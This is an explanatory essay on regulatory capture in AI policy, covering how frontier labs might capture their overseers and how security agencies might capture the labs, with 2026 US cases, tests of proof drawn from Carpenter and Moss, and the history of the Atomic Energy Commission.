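# Two-way regulatory capture between AI companies and security agencies

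## What capture means and who could capture whom

Regulatory capture is a failure of oversight in which public power comes to serve the party it should restrain. With artificial intelligence, this can happen in two directions. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, can come to shape the rules and the officials that oversee them. Defence and intelligence agencies can come to steer the labs, their products and their research further than the public has agreed to.

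Two American episodes from 2026 illustrate the two directions of capture. In May, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the industry's richest men had talked the president out of an order on AI. Three weeks later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he forbade the company to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

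Neither episode counts as capture merely because one side got its way.

### When companies capture their overseers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and other researchers at RAND and Harvard, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from influence industry exerts on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A case must therefore pass two tests, one of outcome and one of influence.

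Capture can affect the text of a policy, the way officials enforce it, or the institutions that run it. Influence goes beyond bribery and lobbying. Wei and colleagues include the job offers that await former officials, companies' control over what officials know, and officials' deference to people with technical or social standing. They also include indirect routes, where a company funds academics or supplies information to the press, and the academics or press then influence policymakers.

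Under the outcome test, influence is capture only if it leads to policy that harms the public, so lobbying for a good rule does not count, and neither does a bad law that a legislature writes without help from industry. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable because regulators learn things from it that they could not find out alone. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, describes technology executives as fixtures on Capitol Hill, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as spenders in politics. This is influence on a large scale, but whether it amounts to capture depends on what Congress then does or does not do, since some of the money may be meant to prevent legislation. The outcome test will rarely give a clear answer, because safety, innovation and competition conflict and people disagree about what serves the public interest.

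Regulatory capture at first had a narrower meaning. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation out. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms already in a market want rules that keep rivals out. Suppose a compulsory audit costs ten million dollars. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay, but a startup may never open, and the established company can then charge more than it could with more competitors. The public puts up little resistance because, as the political economist Mancur Olson had argued a few years earlier, the gains go to a few firms with strong reasons to organise, while the costs are spread thinly over millions of people who have little reason to. A common example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former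 American airline regulator, which did not approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years, according to the Alpena News opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

Most accusations of capture in AI still follow Stigler. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that big labs can absorb such fixed costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports both positions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics raised the same fear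 in July about the labs' proposals for certification.

The commercial motive is real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the labs hold their views on safety sincerely, but also that the labs have little protection from cheaper rivals. The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla that models anyone can download trail the leading closed American ones by little more than four months. A commercial motive is relevant to the influence test but doesn't settle the outcome, because a rule that a company wants for selfish reasons can still prevent an accident. Sacks and Amodei's defenders disagree about how dangerous small, downloadable models are, and whether a rule could spare the harmless ones. Sparing small firms, at least, seems feasible, since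 the frontier AI laws that California and New York have passed put duties only on the largest developers. This also makes those laws a poor fit for Stigler's pattern.

Later scholars widened the concept to include cases where industry gets weak rules, no rules or rules that nobody enforces, and where it influences legislatures, courts and the White House as well as the agency in charge. Wei and colleagues adopt this broader view, and most of the experts they interviewed feared weak regulation more than heavy regulation. A recent example is a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers and that then leaked. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and allowed labs to pay their own evaluators. The government could have blocked a dangerous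 model, but only under conditions so strict that critics doubted officials would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill, which was only a draft and so at most an attempt at capture. Together with Amodei's public proposals, though, it shows how one statute could combine both patterns, with duties that only large firms can afford and enforcement that rarely reaches them.

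Accusations of capture also call for caution. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that allege capture when doing so suits them, and a firm that wants no rules has an obvious reason to make the accusation.

### When security agencies capture companies

Wei and colleagues defined capture for influence that flows from industry to government. In the reverse case, capture by security agencies, a defence or intelligence agency uses its influence on a company to gain control over the company's research, products or safety policy beyond what the law or an open public decision gives it. Unlike lobbyists, agencies exert this influence through contract terms, the threat of exclusion from government business, licences, research money and access to secrets. Influence alone is again not enough for capture. If government testers find a hole in a model's safeguards and persuade the lab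 to close it, the public is better off and this is not capture.

There is a serious objection to describing government control over companies as "capture". Stigler's firms did wrong because they took control of a power that belonged to the public. A government that tells a company what to do is using a power it already has, as it does when it tells drug makers what they may sell, and it answers to voters, whereas the company answers to shareholders. A defence ministry that sets terms for the software it buys is simply a customer. On this view, "reverse capture" is ordinary public authority, and the complaint comes from firms that want less of it.

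The objection holds for most of what governments do to companies, but it overlooks that control can lack open authorisation or fail to serve the public. Control is openly authorised when a legislature or some other accountable body grants it in terms that outsiders can read and a court can check. An agency belongs to the government but has interests of its own, such as secrecy, an edge over foreign rivals and a larger mission, and these do not always match what the public would choose. An order that a legislature openly authorises and that turns out badly is a policy failure, as is a bad law passed without lobbying. Capture by an agency is control that it has acquired without that authority and turned to its own ends. Secret programmes that a statute permits fall somewhere in between, and whether they count as capture depends largely on whether anyone outside the agency, such as a court or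 a committee of lawmakers, has seen and approved them.

Lutnick's letter is a mixed case. He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Department had never used that particular power before, and export specialists doubted that it covers models that customers use over the internet and nobody ships abroad. The letter's apparent purpose was a public one, to keep the models from military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and the order came from a civilian department. The letter looks weak on open authorisation but much less so on purpose, so it is more a warning about how the power was used than an example of capture by a security agency.

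The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes the sharpest complaint about method, that the executive can pull a model from the market with no published criteria, no threshold to clear and no appeal. It also claims that a company cannot take the matter to court. That seems too strong, since Anthropic went to court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting and a federal judge called the government's move "Orwellian".

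### The actors

On the company side, the five American labs that matter most are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT, run by Sam Altman), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, also builds large models and has been less supportive of regulation.

The government body that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presents as a turn towards innovation. It took its present name later. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, which also decides what American firms may export. The Pentagon (now the Department of War, called the Department of Defense until 2025) buys AI for the armed forces. The intelligence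 agencies, including the National Security Agency, are interested in what models can do to computers and codes, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them among the bodies the centre works with on evaluation. The White House sets policy for all of these through executive orders and, lately, through direct bargaining with the labs.

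The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISSI, joined the US government in testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026).

### Four steps of state control

State control over the labs can deepen in planned steps, an arrangement called graduated oversight. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the early template. It moves from voluntary certification through reporting duties and penalties to a licence for releasing a model and perhaps for building one, and it supports licensing only for the riskiest activities. Events have since added a step beyond licensing.

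1. Voluntary testing: in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's centre access to models before release.
2. Mandatory reporting: under their new laws California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials.
3. Approval before release: the June 12 letter made Anthropic apply for a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
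4. Direct state direction: two weeks later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", and the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

The examples for approval and direction are imperfect because Lutnick improvised both under export law, and no legislature had designed them as oversight. They also came out of order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that an executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary mechanism for the government and the labs to work together on releases. The licence requirement came ten days later.

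That sequence bears on whether voluntary testing is really voluntary. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework on August 3, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on the subject, has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato. A lab that has heard this will not feel free to decline a testing request. The formal step on the ladder may therefore understate how much control the state has.

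The risk of capture also changes as government control increases. Where testing is voluntary, the overseer has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it depends on their cooperation. Under a licence, the company has more to gain from winning over the licensing office, and the office has more bargaining power. Once officials are choosing a model's customers, the company can refuse them very little. The field also relies on the labs for expertise. The 2023 paper that recommended considering licences for labs may well be sound, but few people outside the labs knew enough to write it, and its contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as many academics.

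### Why both directions are plausible in AI

The small number of companies makes private dealing easy, and the secrecy benefits whichever side is stronger. With five labs to oversee, a minister can phone each chief executive, and any of them can phone the president. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount how the June restrictions on Anthropic, and a parallel request that OpenAI limit a release, ended within weeks through informal negotiation. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and find it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statute.

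According to Mondaq, the June episode began after an American company told senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's models. This account fits capture in either direction. If the company stood to gain from Anthropic's absence, the letter that extended state control over Anthropic also benefited a rival, much as Stigler would have expected.

Expertise is scarce, and most people who have it work for the labs. Anderljung and colleagues call information the "lifeblood" of governance and list the ways a regulator can get it: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Without these, an official has to ask a model's maker what the model can do. Companies can also lack information that the government has. When Lutnick's department cited a flaw in Fable 5, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of it. A company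 in that position cannot judge whether the order it is obeying makes sense.

AI differs most clearly from airlines and banking in its military value. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the testing centre's core work as measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. To test properly, the centre needs models without their usual restraints. CAISI, as the centre was then called, said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is sensible testing practice, but the same process that the government uses to learn how dangerous a model is also gives security officials an early look at a capability some of them would like to have.

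Publishing test results is the usual remedy for capture, but its future is in some doubt. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI's page still carries a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, so any halt was not total. There may be good reasons to withhold some reports, since a report on a model's hacking skills can help attackers, but outsiders then can't tell whether the testing serves them.

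An agency and the public can have different interests in the same discovery. On the same November day as Amodei's proposals, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The disclosure helps everyone who relies on the standards, but an intelligence service that reads other people's messages might have preferred that Anthropic tell it and nobody else.

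## How to test whether a rule or agency has been captured

Most accusations of capture rest only on the observation that a rule benefits the companies it governs. This is weak evidence because regulation always redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Establishing capture requires a standard of proof, and researchers who study AI have borrowed theirs largely from two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss.

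### Three things to prove

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore prove three things.

1. Public interest: say what the rule ought to achieve for the public, in terms that evidence or argument could defeat.
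2. Policy shift: show that the law, or the way officials apply it, moved away from that goal and towards what the industry wants.
3. Action and intent: show that the industry knowingly pushed for the move, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss do not say what the public interest is. An accuser could base an account of it on what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or on a calculation of costs and benefits, as long as that account could turn out to be wrong. "AI rules should serve the people" can't support a charge of capture because nothing could show it to be wrong. "The government should learn of a dangerous capability before the public can use the model" is specific enough, since opponents can argue that the warning isn't worth the burden it imposes, and anyone can check whether a given rule provides that warning.

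Most accusations of capture fail the requirement to show action and intent. An industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. In his chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter complains that generations of researchers found agencies' decisions correlated with industry's wishes and called this capture without ruling out these other explanations.

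Motive isn't enough either: it is a reason to investigate a rule or agency, but it doesn't prove capture. The most quoted document in the field is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railroads, because it would in time come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, expected the commission to be captured, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that this happened.

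Very few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that kept new carriers out for decades, comes closest, but even there they say proof of industry action is hard to find. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, but they defend the standard because they think false diagnoses are now far more common than missed ones.

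Critics should apply the test before condemning an agency, but precautions need not wait for proof. Requiring officials to publish their meetings with companies imposes little burden, so the opportunity for capture is enough to justify it. Abolishing the agency is disruptive and hard to reverse, and should require proof of all three parts of the test.

### The same questions for security agencies

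Carpenter and Moss wrote about capture by industry. They note that other interests, such as labour unions and activists, can also capture regulation, but they do not discuss defence or intelligence agencies. Their three demands also apply, with some changes, to capture by security agencies.

| What to prove | Companies capturing an overseer | A security agency capturing a company |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | What the rule should achieve, in terms that could prove wrong | What a statute or an open public decision lets the agency ask of the company, and for what purpose |
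| Shift | The rule, its enforcement or the overseer's structure repeatedly moved towards the industry's interest | The company's research, products or safety policy repeatedly moved beyond that authority, towards the agency's interest |
| Action and intent | Companies knowingly pushed, and the push plausibly caused much of the move | The agency knowingly used a contract, licence, threat, grant or secret, and the company would not otherwise have made the change |

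Intent is often easier to prove against an agency than against a company, because agencies act through letters, contracts and orders. The shift is harder to prove, because the company may have signed a secrecy agreement and the relevant research may be classified. The company's own account is also unreliable, since a firm that wanted a defence contract may prefer to say that the government forced it to accept one.

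Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic shows how to apply the questions. The letter documents action and intent. The claim of a shift is much weaker, because Anthropic's complete shutdown went further than the letter demanded and gave no security agency anything it wanted for itself. One order is also not a repeated pattern, although a series of them might be.

### What two studies of AI policy found

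Two research teams have looked for capture in AI policy, and both found much better evidence about companies' tactics than about the effects of those tactics.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a serving and a former congressional staffer, academics, people at think tanks and foundations, and a few Europeans, but approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They gave each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named advocacy, which covers lobbying meetings, dinners and briefings, in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' management of information in 9. Deference to the status of technology executives and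 influence over the media came up in 7 each.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was. Their counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how far it moved any policy. The researchers found their experts through lists, searches and referrals, so the group may not represent the field, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews are also old for this subject. Only four experts then considered donations and gifts an important channel, and none had yet seen an AI company's backers fight a congressional election.

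For anyone applying the test, the study's most useful result is that experts disagreed about what the public interest is. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 goals. They mentioned preventing harm in 15 interviews but were divided over the rest, which included innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty. Two people who allege capture can therefore apply the test honestly and reach opposite conclusions about the same rule.

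*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 mechanisms of capture, in five groups. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles, and the team recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The researchers had already collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from a search around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The most common mechanisms were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, followed by breaches or strained readings of existing law on matters such as privacy and copyright. In 49 articles the team also found an argument that justified the behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

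The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection and in 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The results also depended on the two readers' judgment. Working separately, the readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. This is an accepted method, but two other readers might well have settled on a different list.

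The 27 mechanisms in this study include hyping a technology and complaining of unfair treatment, which a company can do without changing any rule, so an "instance" is not the same as a case of capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their data. They gathered a great deal of evidence about industry action but did not examine whether policy shifted as a result.

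### Working one case through: political money and the order against state laws

U.S. law requires companies and political committees to report much of their political spending, so money is the easiest part of a capture case to document.

Companies report their federal lobbying to Congress every quarter. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the filings for July to September 2026 show $2.15 million for the chip maker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, each a company record. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the two labs used the one in the lobbying law. The labs' lobbying is growing fast but is still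 small next to that of older technology firms such as Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These filings show that the companies lobbied, but reveal very little about their intent. OpenAI reported contacts on cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for rivals that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a bill need not say whether it supports or opposes it, and that a declared sum does not show that any decision changed. The events of that quarter are also inconclusive. On September 29 the White House accepted a promise from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, to regulate themselves through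 internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, which looks lenient. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.

Election spending reveals more about intent. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. One super PAC, Leading the Future, campaigns for a single national framework for AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports stricter rules. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the main dispute between such groups as whether federal rules should override state rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's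 spending on the 2026 elections at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more.

Leading the Future and Public First fought their largest battle in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could count this as a success, but the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the amounts alone don't explain the result.

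The spending may still have discouraged other legislators from regulating AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, who thinks the group wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. If she is right, the effect would be that some bills are never introduced, which spending records would not show. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

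The groups' win rates are poor evidence of influence. Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported and 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money behind candidates in safe seats. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays the figure from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losers.

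The public record is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny relays that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

There is strong evidence of industry action in the elections, but no evidence of a policy shift. The Congress elected in November has not yet met, so there are no votes or bills to examine.

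The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws is a better candidate for capture, because policy did change. Birhane and colleagues overstate the order when they call it a ban on state regulation, since a president cannot repeal a state statute and the frontier AI laws of California and New York are still on the books. But a president can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws, and the order put the federal government on the side that Leading the Future campaigns for.

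Someone who considers the order a result of capture could argue that the public is better off keeping state protections until Congress passes its own. That argument could turn out to be wrong, for instance if many different sets of state rules raised costs sharply and prevented no harm.

On that account, the order moved in the industry's direction. Carpenter and Moss describe displacing state rules with federal ones as a favourite tool of deregulation under George W. Bush, and cite two federal banking agencies that in the 1990s and early 2000s stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. They call the weakening of rules under industry pressure "corrosive capture", to distinguish it from the pattern Stigler described.

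The proof fails on action and intent. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, about four months before the order, with more than $100 million and an openly stated purpose. But most of the money described above came later. The record lobbying of 2026, the New York primary and the November elections cannot have caused a decision made in 2025. Officials may also have agreed with the industry without any pressure. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies regularly tell policymakers that America must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China, but a president can hold that view independently.

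Other records could fill the gap: successive drafts of the order, meeting logs, and letters in which companies asked for particular terms that then appeared in the text. It would also matter which companies asked, because the industry is divided on state laws. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, part of an industry can capture a rule against the wishes of the rest.

Carpenter and Moss think capture is less likely when elected politicians weaken a rule than when an agency does so quietly, because voters can punish the politicians. An executive order falls between the two, because voters choose the president but no legislature debates the text. The fairest description of the December order is therefore plausible corrosive capture, with the industry's role unproven.

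In May 2026, technology billionaires reportedly talked the president out of an order on AI. This case has the opposite weakness. The press described what the industry did and the effect it had, but an accuser would have to show that the abandoned order would have served the public.

### When companies write the first draft

Agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often, is hard to test because it happens before any policy exists to shift. Voluntary safety frameworks are the main example in AI. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the precautions it would take as its models became more capable, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California and New York later required the largest developers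 to publish safety frameworks, which turned the labs' voluntary practice into a legal duty.

How one judges those laws depends on what one compares them with. The public is better off than it would be with no law, since a company can drop a voluntary promise without telling anyone. But it may be worse off than under a law that has a public body set the safety limits, since a company that writes its own framework also chooses how strict it is. Carpenter and Moss allow corrosive capture to be measured against either what the legislature intended or what the public interest recommends, so an accuser has to say which standard applies.

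Evidence of intent is mixed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want lawmakers to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while rivals have to catch up. Another expert thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Wei and colleagues also note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. The strongest evidence of capture would be an earlier draft of a bill containing limits that companies had not set themselves, together with a record of who had those limits removed. Without that, we can conclude from the laws only that companies influenced the debate, which is a much weaker claim than capture.

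Europe offers better material because drafting there was more open. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how a company can meet them. Birhane and colleagues report that drafters, with industry participation, weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The European Commission published successive drafts, so an investigator can compare them and date each change. This comparison should prove a policy shift to anyone who accepts that the code ought to protect human rights.

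Proving that industry caused the shift takes more evidence. Companies took part in the drafting, but so did academics and civil society groups, and taking part doesn't show that companies controlled the result. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Companies therefore had much better access than others, but the meetings predate the code. The Commission may also have changed its own mind about regulation. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was openly calling for deregulation by October 2025. To decide between these explanations, an investigator could compare the companies' written comments on each draft with the changes in the next one, and check whether changes requested only by companies were adopted more often than those requested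 only by civil society groups.

### Accusations of capture as a weapon

People can use an accusation of capture to stop regulation, usually by arguing that because companies control a rule, there should be no rule. Stigler moved from his theory to advising governments to remove regulation, and Carpenter and Moss trace the habit to him. They want further proof before anyone draws that conclusion, and they distinguish two degrees of capture to provide it.

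Capture is strong when it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. It is weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it on balance. One set of case studies, which included the Food and Drug Administration, mostly found limited influence with working checks on it. If that is typical, proven capture usually calls for repairing the rule or agency. ProMarket similarly argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory system.

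Repeal makes corrosive capture worse. If companies have already persuaded an overseer to stop enforcing a safety rule, repealing the rule gives them the rest of what they wanted. An AI testing centre that had grown too friendly with the labs would need new management or stronger powers, because closing it would leave the labs without a tester.

Companies have found accusations of regulatory capture useful. Wei and colleagues' examples of accusations that seem to serve the accuser include 2023 statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future. They also cite Adler's research on Boston, where the language of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of taxis and ride-hailing.

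Sacks's charge that Amodei's plan for audits and pauses was regulatory capture also does not meet the test, because Congress has adopted none of the plan and so no policy has shifted. Sacks described a motive and a predicted effect on small firms. The prediction deserves an answer, but it is an argument about how to write the rule, and Congress could address it by exempting small firms or paying for their audits. Only three of Wei and colleagues' experts discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of the three thought barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

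An accusation of capture can be true even if the accuser benefits from making it, but anyone who distrusts a lab that asks for regulation should equally distrust an investor who asks for none. One practical check is to compare what each said before and after they had money at stake.

Critics of the industry can also misuse the word "capture." Wei and colleagues warn that calling policy captured while it is still being debated can be premature and counterproductive. People who hear that companies already control every AI rule have little reason to support the next one, which benefits companies that want no rules.

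Labs can also accuse the state of capture. A company that dislikes a testing requirement or a licence can call it a takeover by the security services, and secrecy rules will prevent some of its critics in government from replying. The company should have to show the same things as anyone else who alleges capture: what the law allowed the agency to demand, how the company's conduct went beyond that, and what the agency did to cause the change.

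## Where to place the overseer

Whoever can dismiss an overseer's head, cut its budget or withhold its findings has the means to capture it. Under American law and practice, who holds those powers depends on whether the overseer sits in a security agency, a civilian department, the White House, or an independent commission that no department controls.

| Home | Who can dismiss its head | Who funds it | Who may see its findings | Capture it invites |
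|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | The president, at will | Congress, through a largely secret budget | Officials with clearances and the intelligence committees of Congress | Mainly of companies by the agency, though an agency that depends on a few suppliers can also fall under their influence |
| Civilian department, as with CAISSI | The department's secretary or the president | Congress, through the department's budget | The public, if the secretary allows it | Mainly by companies, if the department also promotes their industry |
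| White House, as with the Super Intelligence Force | The president, at will | Mostly the departments that lend staff | Whoever the president chooses | By companies whose executives can reach the president, and by security officials who advise him |
| Independent commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president, but by statute only for neglect or misconduct | Congress, often with fees from the industry | The public, through hearings and written decisions | Mainly by companies, over many years |

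A security agency has practical advantages. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a plan that OpenAI published in June, accepts that only the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and long experience with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The executive order of June 2 already lets the NSA decide which new models count as frontier models. The agency will run them against a secret benchmark and tell developers the result "as appropriate", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Because the benchmark is secret, companies can't dispute the threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA picks out the most dangerous models or the ones it finds most useful. The decision has limited legal force for now because the order rules out mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE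 Takes Flight* (2026) notes.

An independent commission offers the best protection on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving any of the reasons the statute requires, and his administration has argued in court that presidents may remove such officials at will. Formal independence from the president also doesn't protect a commission from industry influence. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, and it kept new airlines out for decades.

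Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent body led by the industry. NDTV reports that his model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Those firms fund it and fill some of its board seats, while a federal commission supervises it. There are only about five frontier labs, compared with thousands of brokerage firms, so each lab would have far more influence on the board and the public supervisor would have to be much stronger.

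### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of the danger of giving one body conflicting duties. Congress created it in 1946 to transfer atomic weapons and research from the army to civilians. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it for safety. The commission also continued to make nuclear weapons.

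These duties conflicted within two years. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the commission's panel of safety experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and refused to publish the report. Outsiders learned of it only because Commissioner Thomas Murray mentioned it to a congressional committee. Trade unions challenged the permit up to the Supreme Court and lost. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though the accident hurt nobody.

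Congress reacted in 1957 by writing the safety panel into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. In 1961 the commission separated the staff who licensed reactors from those who developed them, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners, who wanted nuclear power to succeed. In the early 1970s, hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's scientists doubted the official assurances about those systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and weapons to a research administration that later became part of the Department of Energy.

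The split helped but didn't solve the problem at once. Many of the old licensing staff moved to the new commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators.

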